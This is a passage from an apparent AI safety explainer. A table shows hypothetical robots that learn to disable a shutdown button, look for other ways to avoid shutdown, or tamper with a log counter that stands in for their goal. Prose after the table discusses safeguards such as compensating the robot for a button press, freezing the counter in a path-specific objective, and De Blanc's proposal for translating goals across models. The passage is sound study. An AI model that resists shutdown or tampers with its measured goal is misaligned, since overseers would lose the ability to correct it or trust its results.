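| Optimistic or fatalistic robot | A press stops its work, and disabling the button prevents this | It gains an incentive on Shutdown and starts to disable the button |
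| Experienced robot | Why disabling the button helps | It gains an incentive on Shutdown and still disables the button, but would stop if the button lost power, and may look for other ways to avoid shutdown |
| Packing robot whose goal becomes packed boxes | The log can differ from the boxes | It keeps packing and has a reason to keep the counter intact only if its future work depends on it |
| Packing robot whose goal becomes the number in the log | The log can differ from the boxes | It gains an incentive on Counter and tampers |

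The same discovery makes some safeguards possible, because a designer can't compensate the robot for a button press, or freeze the counter in a path-specific objective, until the robot's model contains the press or the counter. But the discovery also creates the incentive, and the robot may act on it in the next episode. De Blanc suggests that programmers define the goal in one model and have it translated into all the others before they turn the agent on. To do this, they would need a family of models that already includes the button and the counter.
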